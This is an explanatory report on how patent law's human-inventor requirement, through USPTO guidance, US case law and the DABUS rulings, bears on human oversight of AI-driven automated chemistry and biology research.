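# Human inventorship rules in patent law and human oversight of AI-driven research

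## Inventors, automated research and human oversight: the background

Patent law in almost every country requires applicants to name as inventor at least one human being who made an inventive contribution, though countries differ on how large that contribution must be. Lawmakers wrote this human contribution requirement to settle who deserves credit for an invention and who owns it. It now also applies to laboratories in which AI systems do most of the research, where it may have the unplanned effect of giving companies that want patents a reason to keep people intellectually involved.

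Molecule.one, a chemistry company with offices in Warsaw and San Francisco, ran a project of this kind with Google in the autumn of 2026. On October 2 the two companies asked an AI system to find a way to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common fragments join through a carbon–carbon bond, which matters in making medicines. The system combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, Molecule.one's own AI platform, which directs an automated laboratory. According to the Russian-language news report *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия*, it had a concept for the reaction within three days. By October 12 it had a plan of 384 experiments, drawn up in 30 minutes, which then went to chemists for checking and correction. The first experiments did not give the expected result, but after 31 days the teams had a working process, which they say they invented and confirmed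 "near-autonomously". The trade report *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* adds that the process yields drug-like scaffolds, most of which do not appear in exactly that form in two large commercial catalogues. Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, writes that the project would have failed without people, although it spared them much of the work.

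If the companies want to patent the process, they must name an inventor on the application, and neither Gemini nor Maria qualifies. The obvious candidates are the people who set the problem on October 2 and the chemists who reviewed the plan ten days later. If the inventive idea came from the machine and the chemists only made minor changes to it, the companies may have a valuable reaction but no one they can truthfully name as its inventor.

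### What a patent gives, and why it needs an inventor

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for twenty years from the filing date. In return, the applicant must disclose the invention by describing it well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The invention must be new, meaning that nothing already public reveals it. It must also involve an inventive step, meaning that a person skilled in the field would not have found it obvious. The patent's claims, which are numbered sentences, define what it protects. One claim might cover a chemical reaction in general and another the same reaction with a particular catalyst. US law determines inventorship claim by claim, so different people can be the inventors of different claims.

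Novelty, inventive step and disclosure all concern the result. A reaction that a machine found overnight can be as new and surprising as one that took a chemist ten years to find. The inventor requirement is the main part of patent law that concerns how people reached the result.

Inventorship matters legally because it is the starting point for working out who holds the patent rights (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026, *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*). The eventual owner is usually an employer. In the United States, the rights begin with the inventor and pass to the company through the employment contract. British law gives employers most inventions that staff make in the course of their normal duties. German law lets an employer claim an employee's invention but requires the employer to pay for it. The named inventor therefore seldom owns the patent, but the company's title normally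 depends on that person. A machine has no title to pass on because it cannot own property.

Courts have mostly held that an inventor must be human in the litigation over DABUS, an AI system whose developer, Stephen Thaler, named it as an inventor in several countries. Japan's Supreme Court is among them, as the French technology site Developpez.com reports in *L'IA ne peut pas être mentionnée comme inventeur*. The US patent office agrees. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), AI systems may "generate ideas", but they remain tools, like laboratory equipment, of the human who conceived the invention by forming a complete and workable idea of it in the mind. An invention is AI-assisted if at least one person meets this legal test, and AI-generated if the AI system supplied the inventive idea and no person meets the test. A US applicant has no true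 inventor to name for an AI-generated invention.

### Automated science in late 2026

Automated science is research in which AI systems propose, run or interpret experiments with little human direction. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines a self-driving laboratory as a system that selects, executes and analyses physical experiments by itself within a set domain, and an "AI scientist" as one that also forms hypotheses and revises them as results come in. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes robots and AI running experiments around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that the robot Eve at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden now works with large language models and automated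 reasoning to identify questions about the biology of brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes, with minimal human intervention. King grades autonomy from level 0, at which AI is an ordinary computing tool, to level 5, at which people take no part in the discovery process. At level 3 people still specify the objective and the permitted actions, while at level 4 they set only high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. King writes that present systems usually operate in domains that people chose, but this is changing. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working with another system, Maria, found an additive that raised the yield of a reaction used in drug-making for over 80% of the starting materials tested. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous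 Discovery*, the two systems picked the research area themselves, then generated proposals, rated them and ran the experiments.

### Two hypotheses about the inventor rule

Shchetynin and colleagues trace the insistence on a human inventor to three theories of intellectual property: that people should benefit from their own labour, that a creation is an extension of its maker's identity, and that rewards for inventors serve society. None of these theories concerns whether research is reliable or safe. Safeguarding automated science is therefore not a purpose of the inventor rule, and anyone who reads the rule as a safeguard is drawing an inference from the incentives it creates.

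The hopeful version of that inference is that the rule preserves real oversight. A patent on a drug or a process can be worth a great deal, and a competitor sued over it will try to invalidate it. The Taiwanese news report 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) relays a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody that defendants may often argue that an invention lacks a human inventor, and that courts need not follow the patent office's guidance. A careful company will therefore want someone who understood the problem, made real choices and can prove it. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) tells companies to document human contributions and to structure their innovation processes so that they can identify the inventors. People who have to follow the research closely enough to invent something in it are also better placed to notice when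 it goes wrong. The argument depends mostly on that last step, which is also the least certain. The law firms' advice shows what lawyers recommend, but it does not establish that companies have changed how they run their laboratories, let alone that anyone there catches more errors.

On the sceptical version, the rule invites nominal approval, or rubber-stamping, in which a person signs off on work without judging it. Putting a name on a form takes little effort. Shchetynin and colleagues point out that in most countries the people named in the application count as the inventors unless someone proves otherwise, and that applicants need not reveal how the invention came about. Challenges usually come from human colleagues whom the company left off the list, but an AI system cannot assert a right to be on it, so a patent is less likely to be challenged when the omitted contributor is an AI.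 The US patent office is not applying more scrutiny either. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the blog Patent Docs, read its 2025 guidance as an instruction to examiners to apply unchanged case law more flexibly and be more inclined to grant patents. If this version is right, the rule could even do some harm, since a human name on the patent would suggest a degree of control that nobody exercised. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how human control over AI might fail, makes the general point that having a named reviewer is a poor measure of oversight.

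The two hypotheses can both hold, for different companies or for different stages of the same project.

### Contributing an idea and supervising a system

Even a company that fully complies with the human inventorship rule may get less oversight from it than hoped, because an inventor and an overseer do different jobs.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify a person's role in a process by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot produce an output, the person is a necessary part of it, and they compare this role to a gate. If the process carries on but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person stands outside it, like a switch. On their account, human oversight is the second role, and it also requires that the person be prepared and able to step in. Someone who must click "approve" on every output without judging any of them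 is a gate and does not oversee anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review students' conversations with an AI, takes the same view of approvals that have become routine.

An inventor does not fit neatly into this scheme. The law requires a person as inventor for a patent to be valid, but the laboratory can run its 384 experiments whether or not anybody qualifies as one. The law therefore leaves open whether that person is necessary to the research, let alone able to halt it.

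People may also oversee AI-driven research without becoming inventors. In the June project with GPT-5.4, human chemists repeated representative reactions by hand to confirm the automated laboratory's findings, R&D World reported. That is a useful check on a machine, but in the United States it would probably not, by itself, make the chemists inventors, since they were confirming an idea that was already complete. Someone who suggested the decisive additive would have a far better claim, even if they supervised none of the work.

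Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their framework has one layer for the task and another for its oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist who uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in a brain scan belongs to the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. An inventor who works with an AI chemist would belong to the task layer, like the first radiologist. Gaube and colleagues also insist that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. If they are right, a rule that never mentions supervision is unlikely to produce it.

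One reply is that a chemist who still has to invent may keep the skill that a supervisor needs. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, and they note that people who take part in a process are more engaged and familiar with it than those who watch from outside. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's classic 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, for the observation that automation often makes the remaining human role harder while giving people less practice at it. But they also warn that someone in both roles may lose critical distance, and they recommend a second overseer who is independent of the work. The inventor rule can provide a participant who knows the work, but it does not require an independent overseer.

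### Five conditions of real oversight

Real oversight is review by a person who acts in time and has the power, knowledge, attention and motive to correct or stop the system. The last four conditions follow *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a human overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They reason that to avert a harm reliably, someone must have an action available that would avert it, know about the danger and the action, be able to carry the action out, and want to. How much of each is enough depends on the setting.

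Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines the conditions on their list rather than as a separate condition, as when a person has only seconds to respond to a warning. Baum and Laux give timing more weight and ask whether the person can intervene before an output takes effect, however long the review lasts. For example, a chemist can prevent a dangerous reaction by reading the plan before the robots start, but if she reads the log a week later, she can only change what the laboratory does next. In patent law, a contribution may be enough for inventorship if it comes before the invention is complete, whatever the robots have done by then.

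Power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An observer lacks it, as does someone whose stop button does not work. In a laboratory, it would include the authority to remove an experiment from the plan or shut down a run, which an inventor does not need.

An overseer needs knowledge, which Sterz and colleagues call "epistemic access", but it need not be perfect. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. On this point the inventor rule comes closest to requiring what oversight needs, at least in its American form, because nobody can conceive an invention without understanding it. But a person may understand the finished reaction thoroughly and have no idea what the other 383 experiments involved.

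Attention is narrower than the "self-control" in the original list, which also covers being free to act and in a fit state to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise interprets that condition as acting autonomously and retaining attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that the mind wanders. A related danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's incorrect output, or overlook a problem the machine missed, when one's own judgment or other evidence would have revealed the error. This is more likely with more reliable machines, because people then have good reason to turn to other work. How often reviewers miss errors is a question for experiments.

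Motive is the wish to reduce the risk, and conflicting interests can weaken it. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both guard against unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. A researcher who hopes to be named on a patent has a similar conflict, because they have a personal reason to believe the machine's result. The patent gives the company some reason to look for mistakes, since a patent on a process that fails when others try it is worth little and may not survive a challenge. The company has less reason to look for hazards that don't threaten the patent, such as a toxic by-product or a dangerous second use.

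## What US law counts as a human inventive contribution

If Google and Molecule.one apply for a US patent on their reaction, the people they name as inventors must have conceived it, because conception is the US test of inventorship. Judges developed this test in disputes between human rivals and colleagues, and they have had little chance to apply it to AI. Shchetynin and colleagues still described a lack of case law in 2026. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, the US case on DABUS, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled only that an inventor must be human, and noted that the case did not raise the question of people who invent with AI's help. Lawyers must therefore rely on older decisions and on two sets of guidance that the US patent office (USPTO) issued in February 2024 and November 2025, neither of which binds the courts.

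### Conception and the AZT case

The Federal Circuit applied the test in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a case about the AIDS drug AZT. In October 1984 Janet Rideout, a scientist at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome, picked AZT and several other compounds for tests against two mouse retroviruses (HIV is also a retrovirus). AZT did well, and by February 6, 1985 the company had drafted a patent application for treating HIV patients with it, although nobody there had tried it on HIV. The company sent a coded sample to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where Samuel Broder's group could test compounds on live HIV in human cells, and later that month the group found that it was active. Years later, two companies that wanted to sell generic AZT argued that the NIH scientists were co-inventors. They said that in such an unpredictable field, nobody has conceived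 a treatment until there is some reason to expect it to work.

The court rejected this argument for five of the six patents. The court said an inventor needs a specific, settled idea, meaning a particular solution to the problem and not just a general goal or research plan. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists began with the goal of finding a treatment for AIDS, but by February they had settled on one compound and written down its structure, the doses and how to give it to patients. The idea must also include every feature of the claimed invention and be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. For a chemical, the inventor must know both its structure and a method of making it. In two earlier cases, scientists looking for the DNA that encodes a human protein had therefore not conceived it until experiments revealed its sequence.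 Because conception happens in the mind, the inventor also needs corroborating evidence, preferably a document from the time. For AZT, the draft application provided that evidence.

An inventor does not have to believe that the idea will work or have good reasons for choosing it. The judges called both "irrelevant to conception". In 2025 the same court held that one party's doubts about whether CRISPR gene editing would work in complex cells did not make its conception incomplete, as the patent lawyers Jorge Goldstein and David Holman recount in the law review IDEA (2026). But if later experiments fail in ways that force the inventor to rethink the idea, it was never settled, and conception may come only with the first success. The NIH tests were brief and only confirmed what the draft described.

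Under US law, an inventor must know what the invention is, but need not know why it works or even whether it does. An overseer needs to know more, because a chemist who can write out a molecule's structure and a recipe for making it may have no idea what else it will do.

The sixth AZT patent covered using the drug to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. NIH researchers had first observed this effect in a study of patients. The Federal Circuit sent the inventorship question back to the trial court because the evidence did not settle whether Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had thought of the effect beforehand. It did not matter whether a skilled person could have thought of it. A company with an AI-generated result would have the same difficulty if its best argument were that its own chemists would eventually have found the result themselves.

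### Posing a problem, testing a compound, making a compound

Other decisions show that a contribution can count without being a complete idea, and that hard work alone does not count. According to Goldstein and Holman, the patent office's appeal board ruled in *Ex parte Smernoff* (1982) that posing a problem does not by itself make someone an inventor.

Confirming that someone else's compound works does not make a person an inventor either. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which preceded the Federal Circuit, considered a method that used a compound called U-5008. Moffett had selected it along with many others. MacMillan screened and tested compounds and was the first to confirm that this one was active. The court held that Moffett was the inventor. It did not matter why he had included U-5008, if he had a reason at all, or that many of his other choices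 turned out not to work. He had thought of each compound in definite terms, so a single list could contain many conceptions.

*Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016) had the opposite outcome from *MacMillan*. As Goldstein and Holman describe it, nobody had previously conceived the active compound, so the appeal board treated the researcher who identified its structure among several as the inventor. In *MacMillan*, someone else already had the idea. This difference could matter a great deal for AI, because a machine can produce a list of compounds but cannot legally be the inventor of any of them.

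A person can also become an inventor of a compound by working out how to make it. In the Federal Circuit case *Falana v. Kent State Univ* (2012), Olusegun Falana, a postdoctoral chemist working on additives for liquid crystal displays, developed a way to make a new class of compounds in 1999. He used it to make one that was a great improvement, but its performance was stable only up to 30 °C. After he left, Alexander Seed, who had hired him, used the same method to make a closely related compound that was stable up to 70 °C. The resulting patent claimed the compounds but not the method, and it did not name Falana. The court upheld an order to add him. The law firm Finnegan (2018) quotes the principle that if finding the method takes more than ordinary skill, it contributes to the compound as much as discovering the compound itself.

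### The Pannu factors

Falana had only part of the idea, which is enough for a joint inventor. When several people work on an invention, courts apply a three-part test from *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998), known as the Pannu factors. Each joint inventor must:

1. contribute in some significant way to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality, measured against the whole invention; and
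3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

A person who fails any one of these requirements is not an inventor. Reduction to practice means making the invention work, or describing it in a patent application well enough that a skilled person could. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) explains that the test includes it to allow for fields such as chemistry, in which inventors sometimes have no definite idea until an experiment succeeds. Its inclusion does not make someone an inventor for carrying out another person's idea, however skilfully.

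At least one of the inventors must also recognise and appreciate what they have made, since an "unrecognized accidental creation" is not a conception. A successful molecule has therefore not been conceived if it is recorded only in a robot's log that no one has read.

### The 2024 guidance: a significant contribution

In February 2024 the USPTO assessed single inventors working with AI under the Pannu factors, which courts had used to decide which people were joint inventors. A single inventor had to contribute significantly to every claim. If there were several inventors, each claim needed a significant contribution from at least one of them. The office accepted that an AI system might do things that would qualify a human as an inventor, but it gave the AI's contribution no legal effect. Applicants had to cancel or amend any claim to which no person had contributed significantly.

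The office also said it wanted to encourage human ingenuity without "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". This is a policy reason for wanting people involved, but it concerns incentives and competition, not control of the research.

The USPTO conceded that there was no bright-line test for a significant contribution and offered five principles instead:

- Using an AI system does not disqualify a person who contributes significantly to the invention.
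- Recognising a problem, or having a general goal or research plan, is not conception. A person who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor, although constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be a significant contribution.
- Reducing an AI's output to practice is not enough. Someone who merely recognises the output as an invention is not necessarily an inventor, particularly if its properties and usefulness are apparent to any skilled person. Someone who adds significantly to the output may be, and so may someone who experiments successfully with it.
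- A person who designs, builds or trains an AI system for a specific problem, to elicit a particular solution, could be an inventor of the result.
- Owning or overseeing an AI system does not, on its own, make a person an inventor.

IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024), a post on an intellectual property blog, describes two hypothetical cases that accompanied the principles. In the simpler one, Ruth and Morgan ask a free online AI system to design a transaxle, which combines a gearbox and an axle, for a remote-control car. They are not inventors of the design it gives them, and Morgan does not become one by building it exactly as drawn. They do become inventors later, when they ask for alternatives, find that the one they chose needs changes before it will work, and experiment until they have a better design. They are also inventors of a version in a conventional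 material that the AI suggested, because they had already invented the transaxle. Maverick, the engineer who oversaw the AI system's creation and training without knowing about the problem, is not an inventor.

The other case, the USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, is closer to automated science. Marisa, a professor, wants a prostate cancer drug that binds to a mutated protein but not to the normal version. Her colleague Raghu runs about 20,000 known compounds through an existing AI model, which scores how strongly each should bind to the mutated protein. Marisa selects the top six. Naz, a postdoctoral researcher, makes all six and finds that the most promising one also binds strongly to the normal protein. Marisa and Naz then work out how to change the compound's structure, which makes them the inventors of the modified compound. Raghu is not an inventor, because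 entering the data in the required format and sorting the scores took only ordinary skill. Lauren, who trained and maintains the model, is not an inventor either, because she did not do that work with this problem in mind.

In an alternative version, Raghu builds a new AI model for this particular therapy. Marisa defines five properties that a successful drug should have and combines them into a score for the model to maximise. The model then devises the compound they claim. The USPTO counted both as inventors because the model they had built was an "essential building block" of the compound, even though neither thought of its structure.

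IPKat saw a "potentially fine line" between an AI system built for a specific problem and one built for a more general problem. A lot of money could depend on that distinction. *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* (IPWatchdog, 2025) warns that the developer of a specialised drug-design model could be a silent joint inventor of a customer's drug, and so its co-owner, without having met the customer.

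IPKat otherwise had few concerns about the guidance. It thought that any valuable AI-assisted invention would probably include a significant human contribution, because even the most capable systems still needed a specific problem, creative prompting or data processing, and human intelligence to make use of the output. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but it is less safe now that Google and Molecule.one describe a chemistry project as near-autonomous.

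### Why overseeing is not inventing

Of the five principles, the one about owning and overseeing AI systems matters most for human oversight. The USPTO drew it from *In re Verhoef* (2018), a case about a dog harness. Verhoef recognised the problem of connecting the harness's cord to the dog's toes, and Lamb proposed a solution. The court held that recognising the problem did not make Verhoef the sole inventor. It declined to endorse "intellectual domination" of a project as the test of inventorship, and said that the inventor is the person who conceives the invention.

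Under US law, a person becomes an inventor by contributing to the idea, and supervising the work is neither required nor counted. Falana was an inventor of compounds that included one Seed made after he had left. The AZT inventors had little control over the NIH tests, which took expertise that very few people had. A safety officer in a self-running laboratory, however, would not become an inventor by reading every experimental plan, stopping a run that would have produced a toxic gas, or understanding the AI system better than anyone else in the building. A company can therefore meet the requirement with an inventor who never watches the laboratory, and employing a full-time overseer does not help it get a patent.

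A contribution can still involve a good deal of checking. Marisa and Naz qualified as inventors by finding and correcting a flaw in the AI's top-scoring compound that its score did not reveal. The hopeful reading of the inventor rule relies on cases like this. In the alternative version, however, Marisa and Raghu qualified mainly because they had built the right model. They tested its outputs, but their claim to inventorship did not depend on catching an error in the compound that the company wanted to patent.

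### The 2025 guidance: conception alone

On November 28, 2025, the USPTO rescinded the 2024 guidance "in its entirety". It reasoned that the Pannu factors determine which of several people are joint inventors, and an AI system is not a person. When one person works with AI, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention under the ordinary test. If several people are involved, the Pannu factors still apply among them, and the AI counts only as a tool. The transaxle and cancer-drug examples therefore rest on a test that the office no longer uses for a lone inventor, although they remain the most detailed official reasoning available.

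The newer guidance is stricter in one respect. A person working alone with AI used to need a significant contribution to each claim. Now the person must have known every requirement in the claim (its "limitations") so clearly that only ordinary skill was needed to carry out the invention. Conceiving part of the idea is no longer enough, because no other person conceived the rest. On this basis, Goldstein and Holman argue that if the AI supplied a significant part of the idea, the human's conception is incomplete and the patent is invalid, because the AI cannot be added as the missing inventor.

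It is laxer in another respect, because a tool may supply ideas. The USPTO supports this with old decisions that let an inventor use "the services, ideas, and aid of others". In one of them, an 1853 case about the telegraph, the Supreme Court held that it made no difference whether Samuel Morse got his information from books or from talking to scientists. The USPTO has also dropped, without replacing, its 2024 warning that merely recognising an AI's output is not necessarily inventing. On a generous reading, someone who receives a complete idea from an AI system and understands it qualifies as an inventor, because they have every limitation of the claim in mind.

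The newer guidance thus requires the person's idea to be more complete but is less strict about where it came from. Its practical effect depends on whether an inventor must originate the idea or only hold it, which the USPTO did not address. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery* points out that the guidance gives a straightforward answer for a single inventor using a tool, but does not account for differences between AI models or for how collaborative drug discovery is.

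### An enzyme from a self-running laboratory

Suppose a company wants an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic at 80 °C. Its self-running laboratory proposes amino-acid sequences, makes the enzymes, tests them and uses the results to propose better ones. (Goldstein and Holman note that Tencent's ORI system has reportedly worked in much this way on a different enzyme.) The company wants to claim the best enzyme by its sequence, and the only possible inventor is one of its scientists, Elena. The table gives the likely results for four versions of her role, predicted by analogy because there is no decided case like this one.

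| What Elena does | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Only presses start | Not an inventor | Not an inventor, unless understanding the result afterwards is enough |
| Sets the target and constraints | Usually not; possibly, if her design draws out a particular solution | Not on that basis alone |
| Chooses one candidate for stated reasons | Uncertain; better if her own experiments showed its value | Uncertain, with a somewhat better case |
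| Modifies the output | Inventor of the modified enzyme, if the change is significant | Probably the inventor of the modified enzyme |

Elena contributes less by pressing start than Ruth and Morgan did by asking for a transaxle, and they were not inventors of the design they received. Before the run, she has no solution in mind.

When Elena sets the target, her claim to inventorship depends largely on how much she specifies. Suppose she specifies the plastic, the temperature, a natural enzyme to start from and the regions of it that the system may change. Under the 2024 guidance, this falls between Raghu's routine data entry, which did not count, and Marisa's work on a purpose-built model, which did. If deciding which regions to leave alone took real insight into the enzyme, Elena could argue that she contributed enough. Under the 2025 guidance, the old DNA cases weigh against her because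 she knows what the enzyme should do but not its sequence. She may still have conceived a broader idea, such as stabilising this family of enzymes by altering one particular region. If that idea is new and workable, the company could claim it separately and truthfully name her as the inventor.

The outcome is hardest to predict when the person's contribution is choosing a candidate. Say the system offers forty sequences and Elena picks one because she expects it to tolerate the additives in the plastic. Her written reasons would help prove that she made a choice, and when, but they would not turn the choice into conception, since an inventor's reasons are legally irrelevant. Whether she is an inventor depends on whether anyone had conceived the enzyme before she picked it. If a court compares the AI system to Moffett, who selected U-5008, then Elena has only picked from ideas that were already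 complete. If it holds that only people can conceive, then no one had conceived any of the forty, and she resembles the successful researcher in *Bergendahl*. The USPTO's view of AI as a tool favours the comparison with *Bergendahl*, so her case looks somewhat better under the 2025 guidance.

Even so, Elena would have a stronger claim to inventorship if she had investigated the candidates than if she had simply taken the top-ranked one. In 2024 the USPTO cited a case in which a scientist found a sequence with an automated database search and then showed by experiment which tumours produced the corresponding protein. The court held that this made him a joint inventor. If the AI system has already shown the enzyme's merits, Elena's choice adds little.

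She is in the strongest position if she modifies the output. Suppose the best enzyme clumps together, and she works out that replacing two of its 300 amino acids will prevent this. Like Marisa and Naz, she has found a fault and changed the structure to fix it, and she knows the full final sequence. A challenger could follow Goldstein and Holman and object that the machine supplied the other 298 amino acids. That objection seems hard to reconcile with the decisions that let inventors build on other people's ideas, but no court has ruled on it in a case involving AI.

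The company's more practical worry is that her change supports a claim to the modified enzyme but not to the original. If the original works nearly as well, competitors may be free to use it. If Elena tells the system to stop the clumping and it chooses the two replacements, she has only set another target.

### Can understanding an AI's output be conception?

If Elena has not changed the enzyme herself, the generous reading of the 2025 guidance may be her only basis for claiming inventorship. Suppose that after the run she studies the winning sequence, understands it, knows how to make it and writes this down. She then has a definite idea of the complete invention, as the AZT decision requires, and no human had it before her. The US patent statute defines an inventor as the individual who "invented or discovered" the subject matter, and she could argue that she discovered it in the data.

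There are good arguments against her. The statute requires each inventor to declare a belief that he or she is an "original" inventor, which is hard to declare for someone who read the answer on a screen. In *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that deriving another's invention and appreciating what it was did not amount to conception. Elena could reply that the earlier inventors in that case were people, whereas nobody had conceived her enzyme. But the USPTO's 2025 guidance requires the inventor of a new plant to have contributed to creating it, as well as appreciated that it was unique, even when the plant was developed with AI. That rule comes from the separate law on plant patents, so it does not decide the matter for enzymes.

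A court would probably hesitate to count merely reading and understanding a machine's result as a human contribution, because the requirement would then exclude almost nothing that a competent employee could understand. This is a guess, and a company that relied on either answer today would be taking a risk. The answer also affects how much oversight the rule could encourage. If reading is enough, the company needs only one person who understands one successful result after the machine has finished the experiments. Otherwise, someone has to shape the invention before it is complete, and may therefore be present while there is still time to change the research.

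## What the DABUS rulings decided, and how the required contribution differs by country

Elena would have a much better chance of being recognized as the inventor in Germany. She could probably qualify there because she gave the system its task, even if she had no idea what the answer would look like. German and Swiss judges took this more lenient position in the DABUS cases, and the European Patent Office (EPO) has since accepted it in principle. Stephen Thaler had originally brought those cases to get patents that named a machine, and no human, as the inventor.

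### What Thaler filed

In the autumn of 2018 Thaler filed two patent applications in the United Kingdom and two matching ones at the EPO. They covered two inventions. The first was a food or drink container with a fractal surface, whose pits and bulges let containers lock together. The second was a light beacon that pulses about four times a second in a pattern meant to attract attention. Thaler said he had invented neither. In July 2019 he named DABUS as the inventor of both and claimed the patents for himself as its owner.

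In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court described the DABUS applications as test cases. Thaler and his collaborators wanted to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that the systems' owners can patent them. They eventually applied in 18 jurisdictions, according to *Patent*, a web page by the Artificial Inventor Project, which represents Thaler's side.

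For the test to work, Thaler had to rule himself out as the inventor. He told the UK patent office in a statement that a person might qualify as the inventor of a machine's output by skilfully developing a program for a particular problem, skilfully selecting its data, or identifying the output as inventive, but he denied that any of these applied. He said that DABUS had received only general training in the field, that nobody had built it for a particular problem, and that the machine itself had recognised that its idea was new and important. In the United States he added that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention.

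The UK and US courts did not test these claims. The UK Supreme Court said that the patent office could not question them, and that whether DABUS really created the inventions had "never been investigated". The US patent office did not challenge Thaler's account, so the American judges had to accept it. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), a post on an Australian patent law blog, notes that Australia's High Court was less willing to do so.

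The rulings therefore address what follows in law if a machine invents something alone, but they are not evidence that DABUS or any other machine has done so. They also offer limited help to a company like Molecule.one, which needs to know whether its chemists contributed enough to count as inventors.

### Why a machine cannot be an inventor

The U.S. patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual". In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that this means a human being. Congress had not defined "individual", but the Supreme Court had held, in a case about another statute, that the word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Federal Circuit found no such indication. The patent statute uses "himself or herself" for an individual, never "itself", and it requires inventors to swear that they believe they are original inventors.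 The court did not decide whether an AI system can have beliefs, but it observed that Thaler had supplied the statement on DABUS's behalf.

Thaler replied that another section allows "whoever" invents something to obtain a patent, and that "whoever" can include corporations. The judges answered that this section is subject to the rest of the statute, including the definition of an inventor. Thaler also relied on a provision that how someone made an invention does not affect its patentability. The judges said this provision is about whether an invention is obvious and does not determine who can be an inventor. They called his policy arguments speculative.

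The Federal Circuit said that it had no need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. This kept the judgment short and solid, but the judges never explained what a human inventor contributes that a machine does not, or how much of that contribution a patent requires.

The UK Supreme Court also started from a statute, but its reasoning focused more on ownership. The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. It allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone with a prior legal claim, such as an employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Lord Kitchin, writing for all five judges, concluded that the inventor must be a natural person. Everyone else on the list derives their right from the inventor, so without an inventor Thaler could not acquire any right.

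Thaler relied on the doctrine of accession, by which a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. He argued that he owned whatever DABUS produced because he owned DABUS. Lord Kitchin replied that the doctrine applies to physical property that produces more physical property, and the concept of a new container is not physical. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss had dissented in Thaler's favour. He thought it enough that Thaler had honestly said who he believed the inventor was, and that the patent office had no grounds to reject the application over that answer. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Act requires an applicant to identify a person.

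Lord Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had argued that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a "highly sophisticated tool". This remark matters more to companies than the ruling itself, but the judge did not say how much Thaler would have needed to do. He approved an earlier description of the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept, which sounds closer to the American requirement of conception than to merely setting a machine to work.

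The EPO, which grants patents for most of Europe, had refused Thaler's applications earlier. Its Boards of Appeal ruled against him in December 2021 in two nearly identical cases, J 8/20 and J 9/20. They relied on the ordinary meaning of "inventor" and on the European Patent Convention, which gives the right to a patent to the inventor. Only someone with legal capacity can hold that right. The Boards also reasoned that naming an inventor serves mainly to protect the inventor's rights, help inventors claim compensation and establish who is entitled to apply, none of which is useful to a machine. They did not list control over how people conduct research among these purposes.

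In *J 0009/20* (2021), the second of these EPO Boards of Appeal decisions, Thaler objected that the office was forcing applicants to hide the real inventor behind a human name. He said the public had a right to know how an invention came about. The Board found no such right in the Convention, which even lets inventors keep their names out of the published patent. It wrote that how an invention was made "apparently plays no role in the European patent system". That holds even for the ban on patenting immoral inventions, which concerns an invention's future use and not what the inventor did while developing it. On this view, reckless experiments would not by themselves prevent a European patent on the result.

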